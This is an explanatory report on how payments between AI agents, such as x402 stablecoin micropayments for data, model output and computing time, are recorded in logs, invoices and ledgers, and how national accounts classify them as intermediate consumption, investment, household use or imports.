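# Making transactions between AI agents visible to statisticians and overseers

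## What AI agents buy from one another, and who needs to know

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that plans and acts with little step-by-step human direction. Some agents can now spend money. A firm gives an agent a task and a budget, and as it works the agent pays other companies for data, the output of other AI models or time on their computers. These purchases often cost a few cents each and are made without anyone approving them individually. Software usually handles the seller's side too, so a sale can go through without a person on either side seeing it.

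Tax offices, statistical agencies and market regulators built their methods around purchases made by people, which usually left an invoice or a bank entry with a name on it. Their ability to track trade between AI agents depends on what record each purchase leaves and who may read it.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) stresses that the legal principal remains human or institutional even when software makes all the choices. "Agent" is a looser term, and *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, an OECD working paper, finds both differences and shared traits among the definitions in use. Gong's test seems the most useful for studying purchases. Software passes if it can start or shape a transaction under someone's delegated authority. This includes a simple script with a funded wallet but excludes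 a highly autonomous customer-service bot that cannot commit anyone to anything. The script is hardly an AI agent in the ordinary sense, but its payments look much the same from outside, so any count of "agent payments" has to account for such scripts.

### One task and its purchases

Suppose a small investment adviser asks its AI agent what two listed companies are worth together, and how much of that value they might lose in a bad quarter. The agent buys the companies' share prices and share counts from a data vendor, which charges per request. It pays the provider of a stronger AI model to read the companies' filings, and the provider charges by the amount of text the model reads and writes. It also rents ten minutes of processor time from a cloud company to simulate the bad quarter.

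If the sellers accept x402, an open protocol by which software pays for a web request, each purchase follows the same steps. The agent's software requests the item from the seller's server, which returns a price and payment instructions. The agent's software checks the price against its budget and signs a payment. An intermediary called a facilitator verifies the payment and settles it (completes the transfer), and the server then delivers the item. Agents usually pay in a stablecoin, a digital token that its issuer pegs to the dollar and that moves on a public ledger. But Mastercard's head of product, interviewed in *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026), describes x402 as a messaging language that can also carry card payments.

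Ordinary procurement is too slow for such purchases. A firm can sign a data contract, open a vendor account and approve invoices, but, as Gong points out, an agent that needs one answer from one database cannot wait for all that. Card fees can also exceed the price when payments are very small. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports a finding by the analytics company Chainalysis that more than 87% of x402 payments on Base, one of the public ledgers, were for less than 10 cents.

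The first part of the adviser's task has a real counterpart. Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, asked 12 AI models, each with a wallet, for the combined market value of two companies. All 12 bought the same two share prices and two filing sheets and spent $0.030. The researchers simulated the sellers, but the stablecoins were real and moved on the Solana ledger. (BlockRun, the company behind the benchmark, also runs the gateway that the models used, so it has a stake in this kind of trade.)

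The three cents spent on data is a small part of the total cost. On a separate set of 76 research questions, the model Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of $0.0068 per question on data, while running the model, known as inference, cost $2.2028. Counting only the data payments would have captured about 0.3% of what its answers cost to produce. Across the 12 models, inference made up between 58.4% and 99.9% of the cost. Chen and colleagues took the data charges from settled payments and calculated the inference costs from the amount of text processed and the providers' list prices.

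AI agents also make purchases outside finance. Roberts describes a Mastercard demonstration in which a granola-bar maker gives an agent $400 to run a social media campaign, and the agent buys images, music, a script and advertising space. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells developers a ready-made payment service for their agents. The service's documentation, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, suggests uses such as buying market data, paying for whichever AI model best suits a task and renting temporary storage. *Agents that transact* (2026), AWS's May notice of the trial version, also lists "other agents" among the things an agent can pay for. It is hard to tell how often the seller is an AI agent, since a plain web server that quotes a price behaves in much the same way.

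### Where a purchase leaves a trace

The adviser's purchases could show up in four places.

- The adviser's own internal log records what its agent requested, when, at what price and against which budget and, if the firm has set the log up to keep it, the instruction behind the purchase.
- A supplier's invoice names the seller, the customer, the product and the sum due, often as one total for a month's use.
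- A card or bank record identifies the two account holders, the date and the amount, with little about the product beyond what the merchant's name suggests.
- A public ledger, a shared database of transfers that anyone can read, gives the sending and receiving addresses, the amount and the time of each payment.

Few purchases leave all four records. If the adviser has a monthly account with the cloud company, the processor time appears in the log, on an invoice and in the bank's records, but not on a ledger. If its agent pays the data vendor in stablecoins, the only records may be a log entry and a ledger entry. The AWS service sends the log and a step-by-step trace of every call to the customer's own monitoring account, where outsiders cannot see them. Anyone can read the ledger, but it contains little information. The data company Bitquery, which counts x402 payments, notes that a ledger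 does not record whether an AI operates a wallet.

### How national accounts sort purchases

Statisticians classify what an agent buys by what happens to it afterward. Gross output is the value of everything producers make, including what other producers then use up. For most industries, this is close to sales revenue, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). Intermediate consumption is the part that producers use up in making other goods and services within the accounting period. It excludes equipment and software used in production for more than a year, which are fixed assets, and their gradual wear counts as depreciation.

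A producer's value added is its gross output minus its intermediate consumption. BEA describes value added as the value of the labour and capital that went into the output. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the sum of value added over all producers, apart from an adjustment for taxes and subsidies on products. UN Statistics Division's *Glossary of macroeconomic terms and definitions*, which accompanies the 2025 edition of the international accounting rules, gives two other ways to calculate GDP. One adds up incomes. The other adds up final use, meaning purchases that current production does not use up: consumption by households and government, investment and exports. Statisticians then subtract imports, because some of that spending goes on foreign goods.

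A supply table shows, for each product, which industries made it and how much was imported. A use table shows which industries or final users bought each product. Total supply of a product must equal total use when both are measured in the same prices, so comparing the two can help statisticians notice that a flow is missing or has been counted twice.

Statisticians classify the adviser's share-price data in the use table according to the agent's principal. The adviser is a business that sells advice, so the data are intermediate consumption. If a household's agent had bought the same data to manage the family's savings, they would be final consumption, even if the payment were identical.

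### Two users with different needs

Statisticians need complete totals, without double counting, broken down by product, industry and country. They need individual transactions only to calculate these totals. They can estimate the totals from a well-drawn sample of firms, and they don't need to know which adviser bought which share price.

An overseer may be a tax office, a financial supervisor, a competition authority or an authority responsible for AI. It needs a record of the particular transaction, tied to someone who must answer for it. It can do without data on most of the economy, but no sample can replace a missing record of the disputed purchase. According to Gong, an inquiry has to reconstruct which agent acted, under what mandate, using which tool and wallet permission, on whose behalf and with what evidence. An overseer can establish few of these points from an account name, because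 one account may host several agents and one agent may serve several principals.

The cloud company's monthly invoice suits the statistician because it lists the product, the total and the customer, whose name can be used to find an industry code. But it wouldn't help a competition authority find out whether the adviser's agent and a rival's agent took the same pricing advice on the same morning. The internal log suits the authority better, as it may be the only record that connects a purchase to an instruction. A statistician, though, would need logs from many firms in one format, and Gong finds that no common standard for such evidence has emerged. Sellers also keep logs, so pooling them with buyers' logs would count the same sale twice.

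Bank records and ledgers can overlap. As Grigera Naón describes, a developer typically loads an agent's wallet with stablecoins and lets the agent spend them. If the developer buys $50 of coins by bank transfer, the bank has one entry for $50 and the ledger has several hundred small payments from the same money. Adding the two would count the spending twice. An overseer with only the bank entry could identify the developer but not what the agent bought.

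The benchmark shows that even an accurate ledger can leave unclear what a payment bought and who sold it. Sellers in the tests sometimes asked agents to pay again for data the agents already had, and the agents did so in 52 of 108 such encounters. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5.5 sent a seller another $0.001 for the same filing sheet. Both transfers were real, but someone would have to compare the second with the seller's terms and the earlier delivery to see that it bought nothing new. The simulated sellers also shared one receiving wallet, so the ledger would show a single payee where the agents had dealt with several.

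Even with a complete record, an overseer may find no one who is legally responsible. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research handbook, observe that AI agents do not yet have an equivalent of the registration systems that allow people and companies to sue and be sued. They consider requiring any agent that enters a transaction to have a registered person or organisation behind it who is liable for everything it does. But few legal regimes make people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor prevent, and ordinary agency law limits a principal's liability to acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority. That authority is very hard to define when the instruction is as broad as "go make $1 million". As an alternative, they discuss giving agents legal personhood, as the law did with corporations, which would mean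 agents holding assets that a court could seize.

Hadfield and Koh also explain why overseers differ in what they may see. Tax authorities can demand a firm's financial records, and antitrust officials can subpoena commercial details in litigation, because the law already defines firms' obligations to them. Governments have not decided whether or how to regulate AI, so they lack a similar basis for saying what information they are entitled to. The chapter makes this point about the inner workings of AI models, but it also applies to records of what agents buy.

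### How far this trade may grow

The payments observed so far are numerous and very small. TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis company, identified roughly $52.7 million across 198.9 million x402 settlements since May 2025 (*Who's actually paying?*). AWS moved its agent payment service from trial to general use on 18 August 2026 and added a pricing option for buying model output by the amount used, according to its announcement, *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026).

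The rest is forecast. Chainalysis's head of research told Grigera Naón that the trend is "likely to be exponential", and Mastercard's head of product told Roberts that adoption is accelerating. Both work for companies that stand to gain if they are right. Hadfield and Koh are more careful, writing that agents able to carry out long tasks with little oversight "may be deployed across the economy" in the coming decade. They give no growth rate for trade between agents.

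Hadfield and Koh's chapter gives reasons to expect change, though not all in the same direction. Agents that search and compare prices on their own make buying cheaper, which favours more trade. In a theoretical model by Ely and Szentes, described in an earlier version of the chapter, AI can produce either goods for people or copies of itself. If faulty machines that multiply too fast are hard to tell from sound ones, AI ends up producing only more AI, and human consumption falls to zero. Nobody has observed this, but the model illustrates that more trade among machines need not mean people are consuming more.

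Agents may also make large firms easier to run. Agents can share information almost instantly, and a firm can copy what one agent has learned to all the others. In a model that Koh built with two co-authors, falling costs of organisation tip an economy from many specialised firms to a few very large ones. If that happened, agents would do much of the work for each other inside one company that they now buy from other companies. That work would involve no invoice or payment and would leave at most an internal log. The UN's definition of output leaves out most of what an establishment both makes and uses itself. Measured trade between agents could therefore fall even if the agents exchanged as much as before.

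## Intermediate consumption: why these purchases drop out of GDP

Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak of BEA follow one AI purchase through the national accounts in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In their example, a software firm pays an AI company $25 for three months' use of a code generator. The firm uses it to write a custom program, which it sells for $100 to a customer whose purchase counts as investment. The two sales add $125 to gross output but only $100 to GDP.

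All three ways of calculating GDP give $100. The AI company buys no inputs in the example, so its value added is $25, and the software firm's is $100 minus $25, or $75. Final spending is $100, because the program is the only final purchase. The two firms pay $75 in wages, and the remaining $25 is operating surplus, roughly their profit before depreciation.

So GDP includes the AI company's $25 once, as that company's value added, and excludes the second count of it in the price of the program. Highfill and colleagues warn against reading the $25 as AI's whole contribution. The generator may have made the software firm's programmers faster, and that gain would be part of the firm's operating surplus, where nobody can separate it from the rest.

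### Why statisticians subtract inputs

AI agents' purchases can form longer chains, because a seller may have to buy something to fill an order. Suppose a household pays firm A $10 for a report. A's agent pays B $6 for an analysis, B's agent pays C $3 for cleaned data, and C's agent pays D $1 for the raw figures. All four firms are in the same country, and D buys nothing.

| Firm | Sales | Inputs bought | Value added |
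|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $6 | $4 |
| B | $6 | $3 | $3 |
| C | $3 | $1 | $2 |
| D | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| Total | $20 | $10 | $10 |

Gross output is $20, intermediate consumption is $10 and GDP is $10, the price of the report. If A's own staff had done all the work, the household would still have paid $10 and GDP would be the same, but gross output would be $10. If C and D merged, gross output would be $19. Gross output depends on how the work is divided among firms, which makes it a poor measure of how much a country produces.

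The System of National Accounts (SNA), last updated in 2025, is the international rulebook for these calculations. Draft chapters in the UK Statistics Authority's *System of National Accounts 2025 full chapters* (2024) say that outsourcing changes the pattern of inputs even if the technology stays the same. Renting has a similar effect. Processor time that a firm rents counts as a purchased input, while depreciation on servers it owns stays in its gross value added. When firms replace their own servers with rented ones, value added moves from them to the cloud company, and the national total need not change.

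Subtracting intermediate consumption matters most when firms sell to each other. Suppose two firms bill each other $1 million for data that each uses up in its own production. Each firm's sales and costs both rise by $1 million, so gross output rises by $2 million and GDP does not change. GDP would stay the same even if the firms' agents repeated the exchange every day. An investor who looked only at revenue would see two growing businesses, and anyone adding up payments on a public ledger would count $2 million of trade for each exchange.

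Netting out keeps this sort of billing from inflating GDP. GDP therefore doesn't show the billing, whether the firms are supplying each other with useful data or padding their sales. A tax office or market regulator might have good reason to find out which they are doing, and would need the invoices to do so.

GDP can be right even when statisticians miss a purchase altogether. If they record neither C's $3 sale nor B's $3 cost, B's value added is $3 too high and C's is $3 too low, so GDP is still $10. If they record only the sale, GDP comes out at $13, and if they record only the cost, it comes out at $7. A correct GDP figure is therefore weak evidence that statisticians have recorded the intermediate purchases, and the figures for B's and C's industries can still be wrong.

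### Does this make the trade invisible?

These examples suggest an argument that official statistics are blind to trade between agents:

1. Most of what agents buy is an input to something else.
2. Statisticians subtract inputs when they calculate GDP.
3. So trade between agents can multiply while GDP stands still.
4. So official statistics cannot see this trade.

Agents probably buy mostly inputs, but nobody has a full count, so the evidence is the kinds of things they buy. Cloud computing is used mainly to produce other goods and services, according to the United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter of the 2025 SNA. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, a guidance note for the new edition, classes the data subscriptions that an AI system needs to run as intermediate consumption. The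 exceptions are purchases by households' agents, sales to foreign buyers (which count as exports) and things the buyer will use in production for more than a year.

Trade can multiply without changing GDP, as it does between the two firms that bill each other, but it can also accompany a rise in GDP. If cheap data let firm A sell twice as many reports at the same price, GDP would rise, but the reason would be hard to see. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) compares AI with the steam engine. Tables of inputs and outputs, had they existed at the time, would have shown more engines going into production and more cotton coming out, but not the rise of the factory. Someone would have had to count factories and urban textile workers to see that.

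The argument holds for GDP but not for official statistics in general. Supply and use tables record gross flows, so the $6, $3 and $1 payments all belong in them, as one industry's sales and another's inputs. Coyle and Poquiz accept that usage-based payments for AI enter the official figures in principle. However, the tables include these purchases in a form that makes them very hard to find.

One reason is that the tables have no product line for AI. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) point out in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* that, as of April 2026, the US tables tracked three types of powered saw blade for woodworking separately, but every category that contained AI also contained other things. They expect that new government data collection would take many years. The working group found that version 2.1 of the international product classification does not mention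 artificial intelligence either. If the investment adviser's agent pays for the output of an AI model, the payment will probably be recorded under software or computing services in general.

The source data are another obstacle. Statisticians estimate a firm's intermediate consumption from its records of what it bought, adjusted for changes in its stocks. Those records usually do not show which purchases an agent made. Coyle and Poquiz report that statistical agencies do not currently collect data on which AI services firms buy, and existing surveys tend to lump AI with other software. AI built into an office suite or a coding platform may not show up as an AI purchase.

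Surveys of AI adoption don't fill the gap, because they typically record whether a firm uses AI, not how much it buys. Coyle and Poquiz compare two British surveys, from 2023 and 2024, in which 20% and 19% of firms were using or testing AI. A firm would count as a user whether its agent made ten purchases in a year or ten million.

Conventional statistics are also slow to register an economic transformation, Coyle and Poquiz argue, because classifications, data gathering and sometimes the concepts themselves have to change first. A market in which agents change suppliers from one request to the next could look quite different by the time it appears in a detailed table.

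For now, this trade would be hard to notice even if it had its own product line. TRM Labs counted roughly $52.7 million of x402 payments, including any for final use, an amount that would be lost to rounding in an economy measured in trillions of dollars.

### When a purchase is an investment

In the cases so far, the buyers used up what they bought. Statisticians count spending on fixed assets, which are used in production for more than a year, as investment and do not subtract it.

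Suppose the software firm in BEA's example writes the same program and pays the same $25, but for a two-year licence that makes it the economic owner of its copy of the code generator. The $25 is now investment, the firm's value added is the full $100, and GDP in that period is $125 instead of $100.

The protection against circular billing also weakens when purchases count as assets. If two firms sell each other three-year licences to their datasets for $1 million each, and both licences qualify as assets, GDP rises by $2 million. Someone looking at bank entries or a public ledger could not tell these payments from payments for inputs, so a statistician needs to know the contract's terms as well as the amount.

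The draft chapters that the UK Statistics Authority circulated set two main conditions for counting software as an asset. The buyer must expect to use its copy in production for more than a year, and must take on the risks and rewards of ownership. A single payment for several years' use is a good sign of an asset. Regular payments without a long-term contract buy a service, and software that a provider runs for its customers is normally an input. For practical reasons, the United Nations draft also counts one-year licences that renew automatically as assets. An agent that pays by the request clearly does not acquire an asset, since it gets an answer and no lasting right to the software.

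A trained AI model can be an asset to its developer, which owns the software and expects to use it for years. A company whose agent pays for each of the model's answers is buying a service as an input.

The two firms billing each other made $2 million of payments without adding to GDP, but building a model can raise GDP without any sale. In another of Highfill and colleagues' examples, a telecommunications company uses its existing resources to develop an AI program for customer service. Statisticians value the research and the software at $50 each and count both as investment. The company's work therefore adds $100 to GDP, even though it has sold nothing and bought no new inputs.

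A harder case is an agent that rents processor time to adapt a model for its principal. The rent is an input, but if the principal will use the adapted model for two years, the model is itself new output. If it has no market price, it is valued at what it cost to make, including the rent. The computing used to adapt the model therefore becomes part of an investment, whereas computing used to simulate a bad quarter for a client counts only through the price of the advice. If the principal expects to replace the model within the year, it does not count as an asset, which may be common while AI improves so fast.

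How a data purchase is classified depends largely on which rights the buyer gets. Under the United Nations draft, buying the original with the right to sell copies is an investment, and so is buying a copy for general use in production over more than a year. Access for a limited purpose is generally a service, as is the right to use a copy for less than a year, which resembles a rental. Buying information that someone has derived from the data is also a service. The share prices that the adviser's agent bought for one calculation are an input.

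This treatment can change if the adviser saves the prices for years and organises them for reuse, because it may then be creating a data asset of its own. Santiago Calderón (2026), in *Toward Economics Statistics On*, sets out how BEA proposes to measure such assets. Records that arise as a by-product of business, such as transactions and payroll, qualify only if a firm deliberately stores or organises them for another use. By that test, an agent's purchase log could become an asset if the firm keeps it to study which sellers give good value, but not if it merely sits in storage.

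Wasted data can count as intermediate consumption rather than investment. The IMF's *Distinction between maintenance and capital repairs* quotes a later draft of the rules, which excludes software and data from investment when they clearly bring their owner no economic benefit. A dataset that an agent bought twice by mistake would seem to fit this exclusion.

### What the 2025 rules do with data and AI

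The 2025 SNA counts a firm's own data as investment. The 2008 SNA, which the US accounts still follow, does not treat such data as an asset, so spending on them is an expense. The UN's target for countries to adopt the 2025 rules is 2029–2030. Santiago Calderón estimates that the accounting change alone would raise measured US growth from 2002 to 2024 by an average of 0.07 percentage points a year. Measured productivity would be slightly lower, according to BEA's *Research Spotlight*, because measured capital use would also be higher.

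The sources seem to contradict each other on whether AI is a distinct asset. Highfill and colleagues write, "We do not view AI itself as an asset type." Coyle and Poquiz's abstract, nine months later, describes AI as a distinct asset in the 2025 SNA. The draft chapter on digitalisation falls between the two, putting AI systems in a class called "Computer Software, including Artificial Intelligence Systems". It encourages countries to report AI as an "of which" item, a separate line within the software total.

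An AI system can therefore be a fixed asset, like other software, but it has no asset class of its own, and the separate line is optional. Coyle and Poquiz come closer to this in their main text, where they call AI a distinct type of software. Highfill and colleagues were describing US practice, which includes the value of AI in the value of software. They too count AI-enabled software as investment, so the disagreement is mostly about how to label AI.

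According to the working group's note, AI ended up there because AI systems are essentially computer programs, which the existing software class already covered. The group left hardware out of the definition for practical reasons, so a farmer's autonomous tractor is recorded as equipment, with no separate entry for its AI. Training data may already be a separate asset, so to avoid double counting, the note recommends leaving their cost out of the value of an AI system that a firm builds for itself. The later draft allows an exception for data assembled solely to build one AI program and useless for anything else.

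This will do little to reveal what agents buy. The separate line will show investment in AI systems, but an agent that spends three cents on data or pays a model by the amount of text isn't acquiring an AI system. Even a country that followed every recommendation on assets would record those purchases elsewhere in its accounts. To make them visible, statisticians would need AI categories in the product classification and more detailed questions in business surveys, and the working group calls for both. The purchases will still be netted out of GDP, because the United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025* keeps the basic framework of the 2008 edition.

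### Machines that trade only with each other

In "Growth Without Us", Sharma imagines firms whose machines trade only with each other. No household buys anything, but GDP is positive because the firms reinvest their output. If they instead used up everything they produced within the year, gross output would equal intermediate consumption and GDP would be zero, however much they traded.

Suppose a mining firm sells $40 of ore to a machine maker, which uses it to build $100 of machines. The machine maker sells half of them to the mining firm and keeps the other half for its own factory. Gross output is $140. Subtracting the $40 of ore, which is intermediate consumption, leaves GDP of $100, all of it investment. If neither firm employs people, wages are zero and the whole $100 is operating surplus. *We Won't be Missed*, a chapter on growth once AI can do all economically valuable work, reaches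 a similar result for the long run, with labour's share of GDP falling towards zero as computing power expands.

Investment normally matters to people because it lets them consume more later. Here the new machines only make more machines, so GDP could grow every year without anyone living better. Any owners of the firms may grow richer on paper, but if they spent any of that wealth on the firms' products, households would be buying something again, and the economy would no longer fit Sharma's description.

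Part of the $100 might not be growth. If $100 of old machines wore out during the year, the new ones would only replace them, and value added net of depreciation would be zero. The 2025 SNA accepts that value added should be net, since depreciation is a cost of production. It also keeps the gross measure because depreciation is hard to estimate and analysts have long used gross figures.

Prices are another difficulty. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) models prices as those at which consumers buy exactly what the economy offers them, and goods used only in production have no such price. The mine and the machine maker could still invoice each other, and statisticians could add up the invoices. But in an ordinary economy, the price of ore depends indirectly on what people will pay for the things made from it. Without consumers, it's hard to say what $100 of machines is worth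 to anyone.

National accountants do not claim that GDP measures welfare. The draft chapters acknowledge that countries compile their accounts for many purposes, and that tracking well-being is not the main one. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) calls GDP "a production account, not a theory of value" and proposes to keep it while adding accounts that track how people fare.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a milder version of Sharma's economy, with people still in it. If the resources that agents absorb grow faster than productivity, the economy can appear to boom while less is left for people. The paper calls this a "Hollow Economy". In a healthier outcome, agents raise output fast enough to cover their own costs and increase human consumption. GDP could rise in either case, so statisticians could not use it to tell them apart. Household consumption, which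 they publish as a component of GDP, would be a better guide, and it would be zero in Sharma's economy.

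## Who counts as buyer and seller: firms, households and borders

The four firms in the chain were clearly separate and all in one country. When agents make purchases, it is often less clear whether the buyer and seller are separate and whether they are in the same country. Statisticians have to settle both questions before they can record the purchase.

In the SNA, only an institutional unit can buy or sell. United Nations' *Institutional units and sectors, economic territory and residence*, a draft chapter of the 2025 edition, defines this as an economic entity that can own assets, take on debts, carry on economic activity and deal with other entities, all in its own right. It has four main attributes:

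- It can own goods or assets and exchange them with other units.
- It takes economic decisions for which the law holds it directly responsible.
- It can usually take on debts and other obligations and sign contracts.
- It has a complete set of accounts, including a balance sheet, or someone could meaningfully compile one.

Households count as buyers and sellers, as do legal or social entities such as companies, non-profit institutions and government bodies. An individual family member is not counted separately, because families pool income and make many spending decisions together.

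An AI agent lacks the first three attributes. The coins in its wallet belong to someone else, no court holds it responsible for what it buys, and any contract it makes binds its principal, if it binds anyone. It comes closer to meeting the fourth, a set of accounts, since software can log every payment and produce a balance sheet on request. But accounts alone aren't enough, since a company's sales department can keep detailed books and still not be a unit. Statisticians therefore assign an agent's purchases to the household, company or other unit that owns or directs it.

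Sometimes one firm owns the agent and another directs it. Suppose the investment adviser hires an AI company whose agent finds $10 of data for a $1 fee. If the AI company buys the data and resells them, it has $11 of sales and $10 of inputs. If it works on commission, the adviser is the buyer, and the AI company's output is only the $1 fee. The IMF's *Services Account*, a draft chapter of the manual for recording a country's dealings with the rest of the world, makes this distinction for services that cross borders. The combined gross output of the data vendor and the AI company is $21 in the first case and $11 in the second. Their value added is the same in both cases, and the payments on a ledger may also be the same.

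### Trade inside a company

Under the EU's accounting regulation, statisticians do not, in principle, record transactions between parts of one institutional unit. If a retailer's pricing agent pays the same retailer's forecasting agent five cents for a sales forecast, statisticians would not record the payment, even if the company's internal ledger lists it as a sale or stablecoins move between two wallets on a public ledger. Industry tables may show some deliveries between a company's sites, because statisticians also use a smaller unit, the establishment, which is a single site with one main activity.

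Merging B and C in the earlier chain has the same effect, because C's $3 sale to B becomes an internal delivery. Gross output falls from $20 to $17 and intermediate consumption from $10 to $7, while GDP stays at $10.

How the firms combine also matters. If B buys all of C's shares but leaves C as a company, gross output stays at $20, because even a wholly owned subsidiary is responsible for its own production and keeps its own accounts. The United Nations draft makes an exception for artificial subsidiaries. A parent sets these up for reasons such as saving tax or limiting its losses in a bankruptcy, and they cannot act independently of it. Statisticians merge them with the parent if both are in the same country. C has only one customer, so if B began to dictate C's output and price, C might look like an artificial subsidiary, and the $3 would no longer be counted.

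Measured trade between agents therefore depends on where companies draw their legal boundaries as well as on what the agents do. If a company moved its data team into a subsidiary, measured trade could grow even though the work stayed the same. A tax office cannot simply adopt the statisticians' groupings, because a subsidiary that statisticians merge with its parent may be the one the tax office most wants to examine.

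### One agent, two kinds of purchase

A household's agent buys $80 of groceries, which are final consumption. From the same wallet, it rents $15 of computing time for the owner's side business, which sells help with tax returns. If the business is not a separate legal entity, the SNA treats it as an unincorporated enterprise within the household. The buyer is then the same institutional unit in both purchases, but the computing time is an input to the business. If statisticians classed it as household consumption, they would count the $15 twice, because the price of the tax help also includes it, and GDP measured by final use would be $15 too high.

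So even a payment record that names the household correctly isn't enough. Someone also has to know what the computing was for, and that information is probably available only from the owner and the agent's log.

If the side business keeps complete accounts and runs like a separate company, it counts instead as a "quasi-corporation", an institutional unit of its own, however small it is. According to the United Nations draft, countries have found this hard to apply to household businesses. Agents that do the bookkeeping could give very small businesses complete accounts for the first time, but to qualify, the businesses would still have to operate independently of their owners.

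The agent's own work for the household mostly falls outside GDP. The draft production chapter in *SNA Chapters* (National Statistician's Committee for Advice on Standards for Economic Statistics, 2024) excludes most services that households produce for themselves, such as cooking and cleaning, but includes the work of paid domestic staff. The wages of someone employed to plan a family's meals therefore add to GDP, but when an agent does the planning, only what the family pays to run it counts. The draft also excludes software that a household makes for its own use, though the same program could count as investment if a company made it.

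In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found no data on how AI purchases as a whole divide between inputs and final use. They assume that a large share goes to final use, because firms outside the AI industry are still in the early stages of adopting AI. This seems to conflict with the United Nations view that cloud computing is mainly an input, but Carpinelli and colleagues count exports and the computing used to train new models as final use, which reduces the conflict. Neither source reports agents' purchases separately.

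### A wallet with no known owner

The accounts are meant to identify who has a claim on economic value, according to the IMF's *Flows, stocks and accounting rules*, another draft chapter. Suppose an agent pays a domestic data vendor $100 from a wallet that nobody can connect to a person or company. Presumably someone owns the wallet, so there is a buyer, but statisticians cannot tell whether the buyer is a household or a firm, or identify its industry or country.

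The vendor's report of the sale is enough to measure the vendor's output, but not to place the purchase in the use table. The $100 is final use and adds to GDP if the buyer is a household or a foreigner, but it is an input if the buyer is a domestic firm using up the data. Comparing supply with use would show that a buyer is missing, but not which kind. Analysts can sometimes group wallets that seem to share an owner, but they still need to identify that owner. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) expects to struggle to find data on crypto-related activity in general, and in *BPM7 Final Chapters 6 and 11* (2025) it asked its advisers to suggest sources.

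An agent might have no owner, for example if a programmer abandons it with a funded wallet and it goes on selling weather forecasts. Under the chapter that the National Statistician's Committee circulated, production needs an institutional unit that takes responsibility for it and owns the product or is entitled to payment. The unmanaged growth of fish in international waters is therefore not production, though fish farming is. By that rule the forecasts wouldn't count as production, even though customers pay for them. In practice this should be rare, because the programmer or the programmer's estate would probably still own the wallet. A tax office would have just as much trouble finding a taxpayer whether or not the wallet had an owner.

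### Purchases across borders

An institutional unit is resident in the country where its economic interests are centred, usually the one where it has operated, or intends to operate, for at least a year. A company is normally resident in the country that registered it. The location of an agent's software doesn't change who the buyer is. If a Spanish adviser's agent runs on a server in Norway and buys data from a Norwegian vendor for use in Spain, Spain imports the data.

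The seller's country is harder to determine when the adviser is in Spain, the servers are in Finland and the company that runs them is registered in Ireland. *Compilation Guidance for Cloud Computing*, a consultation draft from the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts, works through an example with this structure. The customer pays 100 to the head office, which pays 60 to the subsidiary that runs the data centre, to cover the subsidiary's costs.

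Ideally, statisticians would record the service as coming from the place where the computing happened. Spain would import $100 of computing from Finland, and the Finnish subsidiary would pay $40 in dividends to Ireland. A practical alternative is to follow the payments. Spain would then import $100 from Ireland, and Ireland would import $60 from Finland. The table shows each country's exports minus imports of computing services.

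| Method | Spain | Finland | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the servers | −$100 | +$100 | $0 |
| Follow the payments | −$100 | +$60 | +$40 |

Exports minus imports are part of GDP, and dividends are not, so the choice moves $40 of GDP between Finland and Ireland. If Finland followed the servers while Ireland followed the payments, both would count the same $40. The working group prefers following the payments in most cases, because processing often moves between sites and even the provider may not know where it took place. But several billing centres in Luxembourg send invoices for cloud services although the companies have no headquarters there. An overseer who followed the adviser's payment might trace it only to such an office.

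Spain's GDP is the same whether statisticians measure it by production or by final use, provided they notice the import. Suppose the adviser sells households $100 of advice and uses $20 of AI output from abroad. Value added in Spain is $80, but the final-use measure will be $100 if statisticians miss the import. Errors from a missed domestic purchase can cancel out, but this one does not, because the seller's value added belongs to another country. If the adviser's accounts show the $20 cost, the production measure will still be $80, and the gap between the two figures may alert someone to the missed import.

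Imports can make a large difference to a country's growth figures. Carpinelli and colleagues found that technology investment added more than one percentage point to US growth in the first quarter of 2025, but only about 0.3 points after they subtracted technology imports. Those imports were largely servers and other equipment, which pass through customs, unlike a three-cent answer from a foreign AI model. The United Nations draft notes that many small international transactions may fall below the thresholds for customs paperwork, and that data on foreign platforms with no local office are hard to get.

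Under the new balance-of-payments manual, countries should show computer and information services as a main category of trade in services and include cloud computing there. The draft it shares with the SNA suggests that countries that buy cloud services but produce none check that their imports match the use their own businesses report. The working group suggests finding out where a service came from by surveying firms or using the information in customers' cloud accounts. Laws on where companies may store personal data, such as Brazil's, can also narrow the location. AI would remain mixed with other computer services, as it is in the US export figures that Carpinelli and colleagues examined.

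Coyle and Poquiz focus on the inputs to AI itself. The data centres that train and run a model may be in several countries, which makes it hard to say how much capacity each country has or how much it depends on foreign suppliers. They call for more detailed trade statistics, accounts of capital flows and multiregional input-output tables, which trace one country's products into another country's industries. Such tables could also trace the Spanish adviser's purchase, but only if Spain had recorded the import.

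### Would legal personality change the accounts?

Hadfield and Koh discuss making agents legal persons. An agent that could legally own assets, owe debts and answer for its contracts in court would fit the definition of an institutional unit about as well as a small company does. Having an owner would not disqualify it, since shareholders control companies too. The agent's trade with its principal would then enter gross output and intermediate consumption, and statisticians could record work inside firms that they cannot see now.

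One argument against treating agents as separate units is that most would still work for one principal, on its instructions and at whatever price it set. That is close to the description of an artificial subsidiary, so statisticians would merge the agent with its owner again. The United Nations draft also says that digitalisation does not change how statisticians sort units into sectors and industries, which is by objectives, functions and behaviour. The case against separate treatment seems stronger for agents as firms use them now, but it would weaken for an agent that sold to many customers and bore its own losses.

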